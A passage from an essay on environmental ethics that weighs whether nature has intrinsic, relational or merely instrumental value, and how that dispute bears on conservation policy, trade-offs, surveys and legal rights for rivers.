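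The weak point is the claim that caring about living things is part of a good life. O'Neill admits that he has only outlined a defence of it. He suggests that a good life contains a wide range of goods, and that care for nature adds to them. But a woman who has never left the city may have close friends, children, music and politics. Her life already seems broad, and nobody has time for every good. Aristotle thought that no one would choose to live without friends, even with all other goods, but it is hard to say the same about wetlands. The argument makes it plausible that caring for nature is one good way to live, but it does not show that people who do not care are missing something they need.

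### Hill on appreciating the good

Hill (2006), in *Finding Value in Nature*, suggests that when people destroy something in nature, we should ask what sort of person would do that, as well as whose rights or welfare suffered. He compares them to an heir who waits until the mourners have left and then spits on his grandmother's grave, which hurts nobody but still shows an ugly ingratitude.

Hill describes a virtue of being ready to appreciate what is good in all sorts of things, not just their use as resources. A person who stays coldly indifferent to most of what gives others joy falls short of an ideal, even if this never leads him to harm anyone. But nobody has to appreciate everything. Hill allows that a woman may put all her energy into one great artistic project and ignore stamp collecting and poker without being a worse person.

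This helps with the case of the woman in the city. She does not need to spend her weekends in a marsh, but if she bought one and filled it in for no particular reason, she would, unlike the busy artist, show a lack of appreciation.

Hill sees that this assumes the marsh is worth appreciating. If nothing in nature is valuable for its own sake, then appreciating it is optional, like a taste for poker. So appealing to virtue does not avoid the question of what is valuable. Hill answers that calling something valuable implies that it is worthy of being valued and that people can value it without making a mistake, such as misunderstanding it or reasoning badly. If we learned that people admired redwoods only because of political indoctrination, we would have less reason to think that redwoods deserve admiration. Hill adds that even near-universal admiration would not prove that they do, which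 counts against Morrow's appeal to how many people value biodiversity.

The test works well against admiration that has a bad source. It works less well against the well-informed but indifferent rancher who was a problem for Callicott. Hill can say that the rancher lacks a virtue only if the pupfish deserves appreciation.

### Hloch and natural goodness

*Human-Conceptual Morality and the Intrinsic Value of Nature* (Hloch, 2025) builds on the work of the English philosopher Philippa Foot. Foot thought people evaluate a living thing by what its kind of life requires. An oak needs deep roots, so an oak with shallow ones is defective. She thought moral faults are defects in human beings in much the same sense, because people need virtues such as justice to live well together.

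Hloch revises this theory in light of recent biology and combines it with constructivism. He concludes that some parts of nature may have intrinsic value because of the ends that living things naturally pursue, but that only humans evaluate. He thinks the human role is even clearer in the step from intrinsic to moral value, so how people should treat the environment depends more on their character and motives than on following norms.

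This fits O'Neill's view that a gardener owes a healthy greenfly nothing. But turning to the gardener's character does not settle how she should treat it, because whether a good person would spare the greenfly depends on whether good people respond to every natural end or only to some. Foot's standard gives no obvious way to choose between these.

### Does nature matter only because it improves us?

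All these views are open to the objection that they are really about people. The preface to the collection *Is Environmental Virtue Ethics a Virtuous Anthropocentrism* acknowledges that an ethics centred on the person who acts may fit badly with concern for the environment.

The simplest form of the objection is that virtuous people will think about their own virtue when they should be thinking about the forest. This is easy to answer, because the theory already implies that a man who visits a sick friend to become a better person is not being a very good friend. If caring for nature resembles friendship, someone who rescues a bird should be thinking about the bird.

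The objection is harder to answer when it concerns justification. McShane points out that neither an offer of five dollars to feel awe at something nor a threat from an evil demon would make the thing deserve awe. She thinks the same problem affects pragmatists who say that nature is valuable only because it serves human needs, but that people should value it for its own sake because doing so is good for them. On their own account of nature's value, the attitude they recommend would be useful but mistaken.

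Whether O'Neill makes the same recommendation depends on whether friends and nature are worth caring about because caring about them is part of a good life, or whether caring about them is part of a good life because they are worth caring about. Suppose a lonely man writes for years to a pen friend whom a swindler has invented. His devotion is sincere and may make him happy, but his life lacks the friendship he thinks it has. This suggests that the value of caring depends partly on what one cares about. If so, caring about nature improves us because nature matters, and not the other way round.

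That answers the objection, but it means O'Neill can no longer use the good life to show that forests deserve care, because caring about them belongs in a good life only if they deserve it. The appeal to a good life is still useful to someone who grants that a forest deserves care and asks what this has to do with her. If caring about the forest is part of a good life, she would not simply be giving something up for the forest's sake.

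Hill answers by distinguishing why something is valuable from what it is to be valuable. Redwoods are valuable because of facts about redwoods, perhaps their age and size. This is true even if a philosophical account of what it is to be valuable has to mention how people could respond to things. Hill therefore thinks environmentalists should oppose the claims that nature exists only for human benefit and that every valid concern about it comes from human rights and interests. They have no reason to oppose the claim that it is good for human beings to value wild places for their own sake.

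### Relational value

Conservation scientists use the term *relational values* for what lies between usefulness and value apart from people. Chan, Balvanera and colleagues (2016), including Norton, proposed the term in *Why protect nature*, where they called for "a third class of values". They argued that people rarely decide what to do just by asking what satisfies their preferences or what has worth in itself, and that people also ask how they ought to relate to a place and to one another, and what habits make for a good life.

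The paper defined relational values as "preferences, principles, and virtues associated with relationships". These values lie in the relationship between people and a place or living thing, and are not merely instrumental. The paper found similar ideas in Aristotle, feminist care ethics and many Indigenous philosophies.

A farmer whose family has worked the same land for four generations might refuse to trade it for a more productive farm elsewhere, because she feels responsible for the soil her grandparents improved and wants to hand it on in good condition. If the farm mattered to her only as a source of income, she would have no reason to stay.

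Some relationships with nature resemble kinship. *Why nature matters*, a systematic review of research on nature's values, gives the example of the Whanganui River in New Zealand. A 2017 law recognises the river's unbreakable connection with the local Māori people and includes the words "I am the River and the river is me". Money could not make up for the loss of such a river, any more than it could for the loss of a relative.

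Himes and Muraca (2018), in *Relational values*, make a similar point about Indigenous peoples and Pacific salmon. A payment for lost fishing may cover the price of the fish but not the loss of the relationship, and may even help to hide past injustice. They also cite research in Røst, a Norwegian fishing community, where people counted struggle and hardship as part of living well. An economist who listed only the pleasant or profitable effects of fishing would miss this.

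### Is it a third kind of value?

The 2016 definition is broad. If a man prefers to fish from a noisy motorboat because he has always done so with his brother, his preference is associated with a relationship and so counts as a relational value. Chan, Gould and Pascual (2018), in *Relational values*, acknowledged that what counts as a relational value had become a crucial question. Gilliand (2021), in *Experiencing Values in the Flow of Events*, reports a suspicion that the idea owes its success to its vagueness. The idea may also not be new, since Norton had already described values tied to a community's identity. Kenter and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition, limited to meaningful relationships that nothing else could replace.

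Other critics say that the label "relational" is empty because all valuing involves someone who values and something they value. Himes and Muraca answer by separating the *process* of valuing from its *content*. The process always relates a person to a thing, but the content, meaning what the person finds important, is only sometimes that relationship.

They distinguish relational from instrumental value by asking whether something else would do as well. Rolston applied this test when he noted that salmon might replace pupfish in kidney research. The test can mislead, because a plant that supplies the only cure for a disease is irreplaceable for now, even if people want only the cure from it. A better test is to ask what people would lose if a perfect substitute turned up. The patients would lose nothing by switching to an equally good cure, but the farmer would lose something even if her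 new farm produced twice as much.

So relational value differs from usefulness. But it looks like a third kind of value only if we assume that anything more than useful must have value apart from its relations to people. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argued that a thing can have final value because of its relations. The farmer may value her land for its own sake because of its history with her family, much as someone might treasure a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana. Or she may value her relationship with the land, either for its own sake or as part of a good life. The older terms can describe all these cases, so relational value seems to be a useful name for a group of them rather than a new kind of value.

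Himes and Muraca call relational values anthropocentric but not instrumental, but it still matters what has the final value. An anthropocentrist can accept that the farmer's life, including her bond with the land, has final value, but not that the land itself does, even if the land has this value because of its history with people.

Gilliand thinks that relational value should replace the older categories. He draws on Muraca's idea that value arises in an encounter, before anyone has divided it into a subject who values and an object with a value. A walker who stops to listen to a nightingale does not seem to hear a neutral noise and then add value to it. Gilliand proposes that people experience values as events they take part in with other beings. This may describe the walk well, but people who enjoy flattening a grove with a bulldozer may be just as absorbed, so something other than the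 experience has to show which encounters are good.

A survey suggests that many people recognise relational values. For *Relational values resonate broadly and differently than intrinsic or instrumental values* (2017), Klain, Olmsted and colleagues wrote six statements about such values and put them to 400 residents of the northeastern United States, 253 Costa Rican farmers and 260 tourists in Costa Rica. The answers formed a pattern distinct from answers to the New Ecological Paradigm, a standard questionnaire about beliefs about people and nature. But this shows only that the statements measure something the questionnaire does not. Answers to questions about friendship might also form a different pattern from answers to questions about parenthood, even though both concern people we value for their own sake.

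Appeals to relational value do not always support protecting wild things. A ranching family may love its land as deeply as a biologist loves a desert pool, and the land and the pool may need the same water. Lan and colleagues note that arguments of this kind still tie nature's value to human evaluation. Such arguments are also weakest for species that hardly anyone knows. Pister had a relationship with desert fish, but most people have none. If they ought to form one, there must be something about the fish that makes it worthwhile.

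## What the dispute changes in conservation

People who want to save a desert pool for different reasons may still support the same law. Norton's *convergence hypothesis* extends this observation to environmental policy in general. As Callicott describes it, an ethic based only on human interests will support the same policies as one that includes intrinsic value in nature, provided it covers a broad enough range of those interests over a long enough time. People depend on ecosystems for raw materials and for services such as clean water, and they find beauty and religious inspiration in wild places. Future generations will need these things too. Norton concludes that philosophers who argue for intrinsic value add nothing to the case for conservation. They may even do harm, because opponents can exploit a quarrel among environmentalists.

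### Species that nobody needs

The hypothesis is a prediction about policies, so one can test it by looking for a policy on which well-informed people on the two sides would disagree. Callicott borrows a test from the biologist David Ehrenfeld. Future generations would miss tigers and elephants, so human interests give people a good reason to save them. But most endangered species are insects, which people are more likely to loathe than admire, and few of them will ever yield a medicine or a food. The species most likely to die out are also the rarest and most narrowly distributed. Such species, rare beetles among them, usually have little effect on the ecosystems around them, though a few large predators may be exceptions.

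*Evaluating whether nature's intrinsic value is an axiom of or anathema to conservation* (Vucetich, Bruskotter and Nelson, 2015) adds that a species can lose its usefulness by becoming rare. The American chestnut once benefited people greatly, but too few of the trees are left for it to do so now.

An anthropocentrist can answer that any species might prove useful. Vucetich and colleagues think this is a weak reason to save a species, because the small chance of an unknown benefit will rarely outweigh the known profit from using its habitat. Norton's idea that wild things can teach people better values is a reason to keep many species, but it is less of a reason to save one obscure beetle, because people would still have thousands of others to observe.

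One could rescue the hypothesis by arguing that the wish for every species to survive is itself a human interest. But then the two ethics would agree only where enough people have this wish and feel it strongly.

Someone can doubt the hypothesis without believing that ecosystems can be wronged. Newman rejects strong claims about the intrinsic value of ecosystems but accepts that arguments from usefulness cannot secure everything ecologists want. People may get more from a dam that supplies electricity and controls floods than from the river it replaces.

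The hypothesis also faces a problem because people who believe in intrinsic value disagree with one another. Some want to leave wild places alone, while others want to intervene to help the animals there. In *Conceptualizing irreconcilable disagreements in the nature futures framework*, Elliott Woodhouse uses this disagreement to show that no single policy follows from valuing nature for its own sake. An anthropocentrist may agree with some of these people about a particular park, but cannot agree with all of them.

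It is therefore reasonable to expect convergence for clean rivers or a stable climate, on which people plainly depend, but not for rare insects and desert fish.

### Right reasons

Callicott also argues that intrinsic value would matter even if Norton were right about policy, because people should do the right thing for the right reason. He imagines Abraham Lincoln trying to end slavery by appealing to the slave owners' interests. Lincoln could have pointed out that employers can lay off hired workers in slack seasons, while owners must feed slaves all year and pay to guard them. He could have added that freeing their slaves would give the owners a chance to improve their own values. Such arguments might have avoided a war, but they would have left out what was wrong with slavery. Callicott does not object to using them alongside the right reason.

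The comparison is effective because we already believe that enslaved people matter for their own sake. Norton does not believe this about beetles, so he can say that human interests *are* the right reason to save them. The comparison therefore cannot show that beetles have final value. It does show a practical weakness in arguments from self-interest, because they stop working when circumstances change. If slavery had become more profitable, Lincoln's imaginary argument would have favoured keeping it. Similarly, a forest that people protect only because it filters their water loses its protection when a treatment plant can filter it more cheaply.

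### The burden of proof

Callicott's other reply comes from the philosopher Warwick Fox, who thinks that recognising intrinsic value would change who has to justify themselves. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If natural things have only instrumental value, people may interfere with them for any reason, unless an objector can show that leaving them alone would be more useful.
2. If natural things have intrinsic value, people may interfere with them only if they can give a sufficient justification.
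3. So recognising intrinsic value moves the burden of proof from those who want to protect nature to those who want to interfere with it.

Fox thinks that we may still harm something with intrinsic value, but only if we justify it first. States imprison people, who have intrinsic value, but they must hold a trial first. Callicott applies the idea to old-growth forests. When he wrote, in 1995, a timber company could fell one without giving a reason, and environmentalists had to go to court to stop it. If the law recognised the forest's intrinsic value, the company would have to go to court for permission.

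The burden of proof matters most when nobody is sure of the facts. Suppose a rancher wants to pump groundwater and hydrologists cannot tell whether this will dry up a spring. One rule allows the pumping until somebody proves that it does harm, while the other forbids it until the rancher proves that the spring is safe. Under the first rule, a fish that lives only in that spring may die out before anyone can prove the harm.

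But Fox's opening premise is too strong. A city's reservoir has only instrumental value, yet people may not pour chemicals into it just because no one has objected. Lawmakers can put the burden on polluters and developers for the sake of other people. They can also do so for species without taking a position on intrinsic value. The U.S. Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their projects do not jeopardise a listed species, but Justus, Colyvan and colleagues (2009) report in *Buying into conservation* that neither the act nor later court decisions mention intrinsic value.

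Fox's point matters more for things that no human interest protects. A developer has nothing to justify in harming a useless beetle unless the beetle has final value, in which case the developer must justify the harm. Fox's argument does not settle how good that justification has to be, and a law that accepted any profit as sufficient would change very little.

### A choice with $10 million

The weight given to final value determines how much it changes a decision. Suppose a conservation agency has $10 million, enough for one of two projects. It can restore a wetland, which would protect a town from floods and save one species of snail, or it can buy a spring and a forest, which together would save five species. Economists put the benefits to people at $25 million for the wetland and $9 million for the spring and forest. Neither figure includes anything for the mere survival of a species.

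If only the benefits to people count, the agency should restore the wetland. It should not buy the spring and forest even if the wetland is unavailable, because they cost more than they return.

Now suppose the agency also counts each species in its own right. Let *v* be the benefit to people, in millions of dollars, that the agency would give up to save one species for its own sake. The wetland is then worth 25 + *v*, and the spring and forest are worth 9 + 5*v*. The two are equal when *v* = 4, so the agency would choose the spring and forest if it counted each species for more than $4 million.

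| Weight of each species | Wetland | Spring and forest | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $25 million | $9 million | Wetland |
| $1 million | $26 million | $14 million | Wetland |
| $4 million | $29 million | $29 million | Equal |
| $5 million | $30 million | $34 million | Spring and forest |

The weight is the rate at which the agency trades off two things it cares about, rather than a price, since nobody is selling the species.

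An official who gives each species a weight of $1 million would restore the wetland, as an anthropocentrist would, even though they disagree about what has final value. A colleague who also believes that species matter for their own sake, but who chooses a weight of $5 million, would not restore it. So whether the two ethics converge in a given case depends on the weight and on how much people stand to gain. If the wetland were worth only $15 million to people, any weight above $1.5 million would change the choice.

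If the value of nature were infinite, as some writers say, both projects would have infinite value, because each saves at least one species. Adding up the value would then give the agency no reason to save five species rather than one. Justus and colleagues add that people would have to protect anything of infinite value, even if that meant losing everything of finite value.

The calculation treats all species alike and adds them up. The agency might reasonably give more weight to a species with no close relatives, or value the forest as a whole. Someone who believes people owe species respect may refuse to trade them against flood protection at any fixed rate. But that person still has to choose between the projects, because there is not enough money for both.

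### What people would pay for a species to exist

An anthropocentrist can argue for protecting the spring and forest on other grounds. Suppose two million households would each pay something for a species to survive, even though they will never see it. Their offers for that species would have to total more than $4 million, or more than $2 per household, to change the choice.

These households are paying for what economists call *existence value*. *Why Intrinsic Value Is a Poor Basis for Conservation Decisions* (Maguire and Justus, 2008) defines it as the satisfaction people get from knowing that species and ecosystems remain, even if they never experience them directly. Researchers can estimate it by asking people how much they would pay, or how much they would accept in return for a loss.

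The result depends on facts about the households that have nothing to do with the species. If there were only one million households, each would have to offer more than $4 to produce the same total. Households would offer nothing for a species they had never heard of, but a film about it could change that. The offers also depend on what people can afford. Vucetich and colleagues point out that a similar method values a "statistical life" at about $7 million in a developed country and about a seventh of that in a developing one. Hardly anyone concludes from this that a person in a developing country matters a seventh as much.

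A deeper difference arises if existence value consists in satisfaction, because the agency could then let the species die out, conceal the news and leave every household just as satisfied. Most people who had offered $2 would feel cheated, because they wanted the species to survive, not just to believe that it had. Their offers may therefore be good evidence that they value the species for its own sake. But the total shows only how much they would give up for the species, not how much it matters or whether it matters at all.

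### A new kind of conservation

Conservation scientists have their own version of the dispute. In 1985 the American biologist Michael Soulé set out principles for conservation biology, then a young field. According to the summary in *What Is Conservation Science?* (Kareiva and Marvier, 2012), four of them were statements of value: that the diversity of organisms, ecological complexity and evolution are all good, and that the diversity of life has intrinsic value regardless of its usefulness.

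Kareiva, of The Nature Conservancy, and Marvier thought this left out people. They proposed a broader "conservation science" with improving human well-being as a key goal. In their view, no place on Earth is free of human influence, and attempts to create such places have often driven poor people off their land. Such attempts can also harm habitat, which seriously declined in India's Keoladeo Ghana National Park when officials banned livestock grazing.

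Kareiva and Marvier replaced Soulé's statements of value with practical advice. They said conservationists should work in landscapes that people have altered, win public support, cooperate with corporations, pursue economic and conservation goals together, and respect human rights. They summed this up as "conservation for people rather than from people".

To show that public support was at risk, they cited Gallup polls that asked Americans whether to put the environment or economic growth first. In 1984, 61 percent chose the environment, and in 2011 only 36 percent did. But the later poll came soon after a deep recession, so the drop may be due more to unemployment than to a lasting loss of interest in nature.

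Kareiva and Marvier did not deny that species have intrinsic value, and said they had no wish to undermine ethical motives for conservation. An ecocentrist could accept most of their advice, including the rule about human rights. The disagreement becomes sharper when a project helps people but harms wildlife, or the reverse. If the agency follows their advice to maximise both kinds of benefit, it still needs to know how much of one to give up for the other, because the wetland is better for people and the spring and forest are better for species.

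### Can intrinsic value guide a decision?

Maguire and Justus argued in 2008 that intrinsic value is no help with this. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Conservation decisions involve trade-offs.
2. To make a trade-off well, people have to compare the values at stake.
3. Nobody has a way to compare intrinsic value with other values, or the intrinsic value of one thing with that of another.
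4. So intrinsic value is a poor basis for conservation decisions.

Conservationists face trade-offs even when nobody wants to build anything. Peregrine falcons, for example, were eating the chicks and adults of the California least tern when both species were endangered. A warden cannot decide which bird to protect just by saying that both have intrinsic value. Maguire and Justus also observe that all kinds of species are eligible for protection under the Endangered Species Act, but that limited money forces officials to set priorities. Officials have favoured species that are large, appealing or unlike any others.

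The premise about comparison is the doubtful one, and one of their own examples counts against it. They note that many people think human life has intrinsic value, yet governments set speed limits that trade some lives for faster journeys. If people can make such trade-offs with human lives, they can make them with terns. The agency in the example did so by choosing a weight for each species. It had no way to find the *right* weight, but a survey of what people want can't supply that either, because it measures how much they would give up for clean water or a fine view, not how much they should.

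Justus, Maguire and colleagues give a fuller version of the argument. They recommend methods in which decision-makers score several goals separately and then choose how much of one goal to trade for another. For example, a government might decide how much loss of biodiversity to accept for a given cut in greenhouse gases. They believe these methods can include only instrumental values, because stakeholders can report how much they care about something, whereas intrinsic value does not depend on what anyone cares about.

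But Justus and colleagues use "instrumental" very broadly, for any value that depends on valuers. On that definition, a woman who loves a forest for its own sake gives it instrumental value, and so does anyone who values nature for itself in the way Callicott describes. Justus and colleagues also define existence value more broadly than Maguire and Justus had the year before, as the value a thing has merely because people value its continued existence, whether or not this gives them satisfaction. This comes close to final value with its source in people. They admit that part of the debate may be about words. They are really arguing against the use of *objective* value in planning, and planners could still count species that people value for their own sake.

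*Intrinsic Value Can Help Conservation* (2009), a letter of reply, concedes that intrinsic value cannot be the only basis for a decision but argues that it gives conservation its purpose. This position is sensible, if limited, since an agency that did not care about species would never have put the spring and forest on its list.

Vucetich and colleagues defend a larger role for intrinsic value, saying that something that has it deserves respect, just treatment or concern for its welfare. They deny that this is too vague to use, since fairness is also hard to quantify and people still rely on it. They argue that calling a wetland priceless means that money is the wrong way to express its value, not that its value is infinite. On this view, nobody should replace the wetland with a water treatment plant just because the plant does better in a cost-benefit analysis.

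They propose replacing such an analysis with questions about fairness, need and equality. Is it fair to kill cowbirds to save warblers, when people are a major reason why there are so many cowbirds? Is it just to build a shopping centre that people want but do not need by destroying habitat that animals do need? An official who asked these questions would notice things that a sum of benefits leaves out. The questions work best for individual animals, which can be in need and which people can treat unfairly. It is harder to see what fairness to a species would be, particularly if achieving it means killing cowbirds.

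The argument continued in 2026, when Newman raised a similar complaint about the Conguillío Statement, which 33 ecologists had signed as authors. He accepts intrinsic value in Morrow's weak sense but thinks conservationists can defend their goals without making it the foundation.

### What conservationists and the public believe

The published debate makes conservationists look more divided than they are. *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 9,264 conservationists in 149 countries. Respondents rated their agreement with 38 statements, and their answers varied along three main dimensions. Only 2.3 percent leaned against "science-led ecocentrism" and only 5.4 percent against "people-centred conservation", so the great majority favoured both. Opinion was more divided about "conservation through capitalism",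 which 28.1 percent leaned against.

The score for ecocentrism combines the view that conserving nature for its own sake should be a goal with other views, such as that conservation goals should rest on science and that most of these goals require strict protected areas. An anthropocentrist could agree with several of these views, so the 2.3 percent figure does not measure how many people deny that nature has final value. The survey also had no question that made people choose between wildlife and human welfare, and conservationists who favour both in general might still disagree about the wetland and the spring.

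The respondents were not a representative sample either. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists and social media. According to the supplement by Sandbrook and colleagues, 38.1 percent came from Europe and 25.4 percent from North America, but only 4.7 percent from Africa. This imbalance matters because respondents from Africa, Asia and South and Central America tended to favour people-centred conservation more and ecocentrism less.

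Many conservationists worry about relying on economic arguments. The Cambridge Conservation Initiative's *Conservationists share 'core aims' but clash over ways forward, study finds* (2019) reports that 61 percent of respondents to the same survey thought economic arguments for conservation are risky, and 73 percent saw a danger that these arguments will displace other motives. Yet 84 percent agreed that corporations can be a positive force.

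Public opinion is hard to measure because survey questions often conflate different beliefs. Vucetich and colleagues examined 42 statements that researchers had used to distinguish anthropocentrists from their opponents, and found that most could misclassify people. For example, an anthropocentrist who enjoys natural environments would agree with "It makes me sad to see natural environments destroyed". Another statement was that wildlife would have value even if there were no people around to enjoy it. Someone who values wildlife for its own sake but thinks all value comes from people would disagree.

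Vucetich and colleagues use statements that avoid these problems and conclude that a large majority of people believe at least some part of nature has intrinsic value. Their evidence includes a survey representing more than 2,700 households in Ohio. They also cite *An Inquiry Concerning the Acceptance of Intrinsic Value Theories of Nature*, for which Butler and Acott interviewed one representative from each of twenty of England's largest landowning organisations.

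In Ohio, however, people who believed that wildlife has intrinsic value differed only slightly from the rest in whether they would accept killing a bear. The survey described a bear near homes where children and pets were playing, a bear that had raided a dustbin and a bird feeder, and a bear that had broken into houses. For the bear that had broken into houses, there was no significant difference between the two groups.

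Vucetich and colleagues find this unsurprising, since someone can believe that a bear matters for its own sake and still think there is a good enough reason to shoot it. That is true, but raiding a dustbin is hardly a compelling reason. Another possibility is that many people agree with a statement about intrinsic value because they don't have to give anything up by agreeing.

### Which arguments win support

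The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh thinks conservation biologists would be prudent to use only instrumental arguments in scientific journals and public policy forums, and to keep arguments from intrinsic value for more informal settings. Vucetich and colleagues reply that the two kinds of argument do not compete, and that together they should persuade more people than either would alone. They add that many people may be moved by intrinsic value and wrongly suppose that few others are, though they acknowledge that nobody had yet tested this.

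Experiments on messages give little support to either side. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Value-Framing and Message Valence on Audience Engagement Across Countries* reports a real online fundraising campaign in five countries. The advertisements used "intrinsic" or "extrinsic" appeals and were positive or negative in tone. Neither the type of appeal nor the tone had a significant effect on how often people clicked. Nobody donated, so the campaign could not show which appeal raises more money.

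Earlier studies have had mixed results. *Message Framing for Environmental Topics* cites some that favour intrinsic appeals over extrinsic ones, one that found no difference and one that recommends combining them. It also mentions that extrinsic appeals might be worth avoiding, because people who think they are acting for a reward may become less willing to act without one. "Intrinsic" here refers partly to a person's motives. Someone can have an intrinsic motive, such as wanting to help future children, without thinking that a forest matters for its own sake. These studies therefore do not isolate the effect of telling people that nature has final value.

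The audience probably matters more than the wording. *Impacts of ecosystem service message framing and dynamic social norms*, by Simons, Bradbury and Evans, cites research in which messages about the intrinsic value of biodiversity succeeded with people who already cared strongly about nature. If so, a campaigner might talk about intrinsic value to members of a wildlife trust and about flooding to a town council, without believing that either argument was false.

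### Treaties and the Nature Futures Framework

International agreements have referred to intrinsic value for decades. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that almost every country has joined, opens by recognising "the intrinsic value of biological diversity" and then lists its ecological, genetic, social, economic, scientific, educational, cultural, recreational and aesthetic values. This wording is in the preamble, which explains why governments made the treaty but imposes no duties on them. The articles that follow commit governments to conserve biodiversity, use it sustainably and share fairly the benefits of its genetic resources. They also affirm that each state has a sovereign right to exploit its own resources. An anthropocentrist could accept all of this except perhaps the reference to intrinsic value, which would settle very little for an ecocentrist.

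The biodiversity body IPBES has tried to bring different values into planning. Its 2022 assessment of the values of nature distinguished intrinsic, instrumental and relational values. It concluded that governments had relied too much on a narrow set of values, especially those that markets reflect. Woodhouse reports that IPBES regards matching policies to the values people hold as a "deep leverage point" for changing how societies treat nature.

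Planners use the triangular Nature Futures Framework to design possible futures for a region. Its corners represent intrinsic value ("Nature for Nature"), instrumental value ("Nature for Society") and relational value ("Nature as Culture"). The framework's developers expect most people to fall somewhere between the corners.

*Conceptualizing irreconcilable disagreements in the nature futures framework* rejects this picture of the edge between intrinsic and instrumental value. Either nature has some value beyond its usefulness or it has none, so nobody can consistently hold a position in between. Woodhouse suspects that the edge looks like a smooth scale because planners have replaced values with policies without saying so. Policies do range from farming a whole valley to leaving all of it wild. But a person's place on that range does not reveal their values, because an anthropocentrist may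 want a large wilderness for its beauty and an ecocentrist may want people to manage it closely. He suggests either leaving the middle of the triangle empty or using the triangle openly to map policies.

He is right that people should not infer values from policies. But the agency's choice suggests another way to understand the boundary between giving a species no weight of its own and giving it some. The two differ in kind, but the weight can be anything from one dollar to many millions. Someone who chose one dollar would almost always make the same decisions as an anthropocentrist. A scale of weights would therefore make sense, as long as planners asked people about the weights directly.

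Another problem is that a workshop that applied the framework's definition of intrinsic value strictly would have no obvious place for Callicott's view. The framework defines intrinsic value as independent of any human experience or evaluation, which makes it objective value. Callicott values the pupfish for its own sake but thinks that its value comes from people, so his view does not belong at the "Nature for Nature" corner. It does not belong at "Nature for Society" either, because he does not value the fish for its usefulness.

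### Rivers with rights

Vucetich and colleagues list Ecuador, Bolivia, Switzerland and several American cities among those with legal provisions that assert the intrinsic value of parts of nature. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature rights that people can enforce in court.

The idea of giving natural objects legal rights goes back to Christopher Stone's 1972 proposal. Stone thought a natural object would have legal rights only if someone could bring a case in its name, the court took account of the injury to the object itself, and any remedy was for its benefit. Since a river cannot bring a case itself, a court would appoint a guardian to act for it, as courts do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. Stone did not think the guardian's task would be especially hard. He said he could tell when his lawn needed water more confidently than a government lawyer could tell what the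 United States wanted.

In the Devils Hole case, the government sued over its own right to the water, and the judge found that losing the fish would injure the United States. Under Stone's rules, a guardian could have sued on behalf of the pool, even if the government had sided with the ranch. The court would have counted the damage to the rock shelf and the fish as harm to the pool, and any money the Cappaerts had to pay would have gone towards restoring it.

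Giving something legal personality doesn't require a belief in its intrinsic value. Companies and ships have long been able to sue or be sued in their own names, and people don't generally infer from this that they matter for their own sake. Lawmakers grant legal personality when it is a convenient way to protect some interest, which may be entirely human.

The 2017 law that made New Zealand's Whanganui River a legal person also settled a long-standing Māori claim against the government. Two people act for the river, one nominated by the government and the other by the Māori groups with interests in it. People can support the law because the river matters for its own sake, because its kinship with the local Māori people matters, or because the government had wronged the people who made the claim.

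People who believe nature has intrinsic value also need not support giving it legal rights. A river's legal guardian may have no money for scientists or lawyers, or may misjudge what the river needs. Someone who wanted to save the pupfish for its own sake could reasonably prefer a well-funded park service that counts the fish and monitors the water level.
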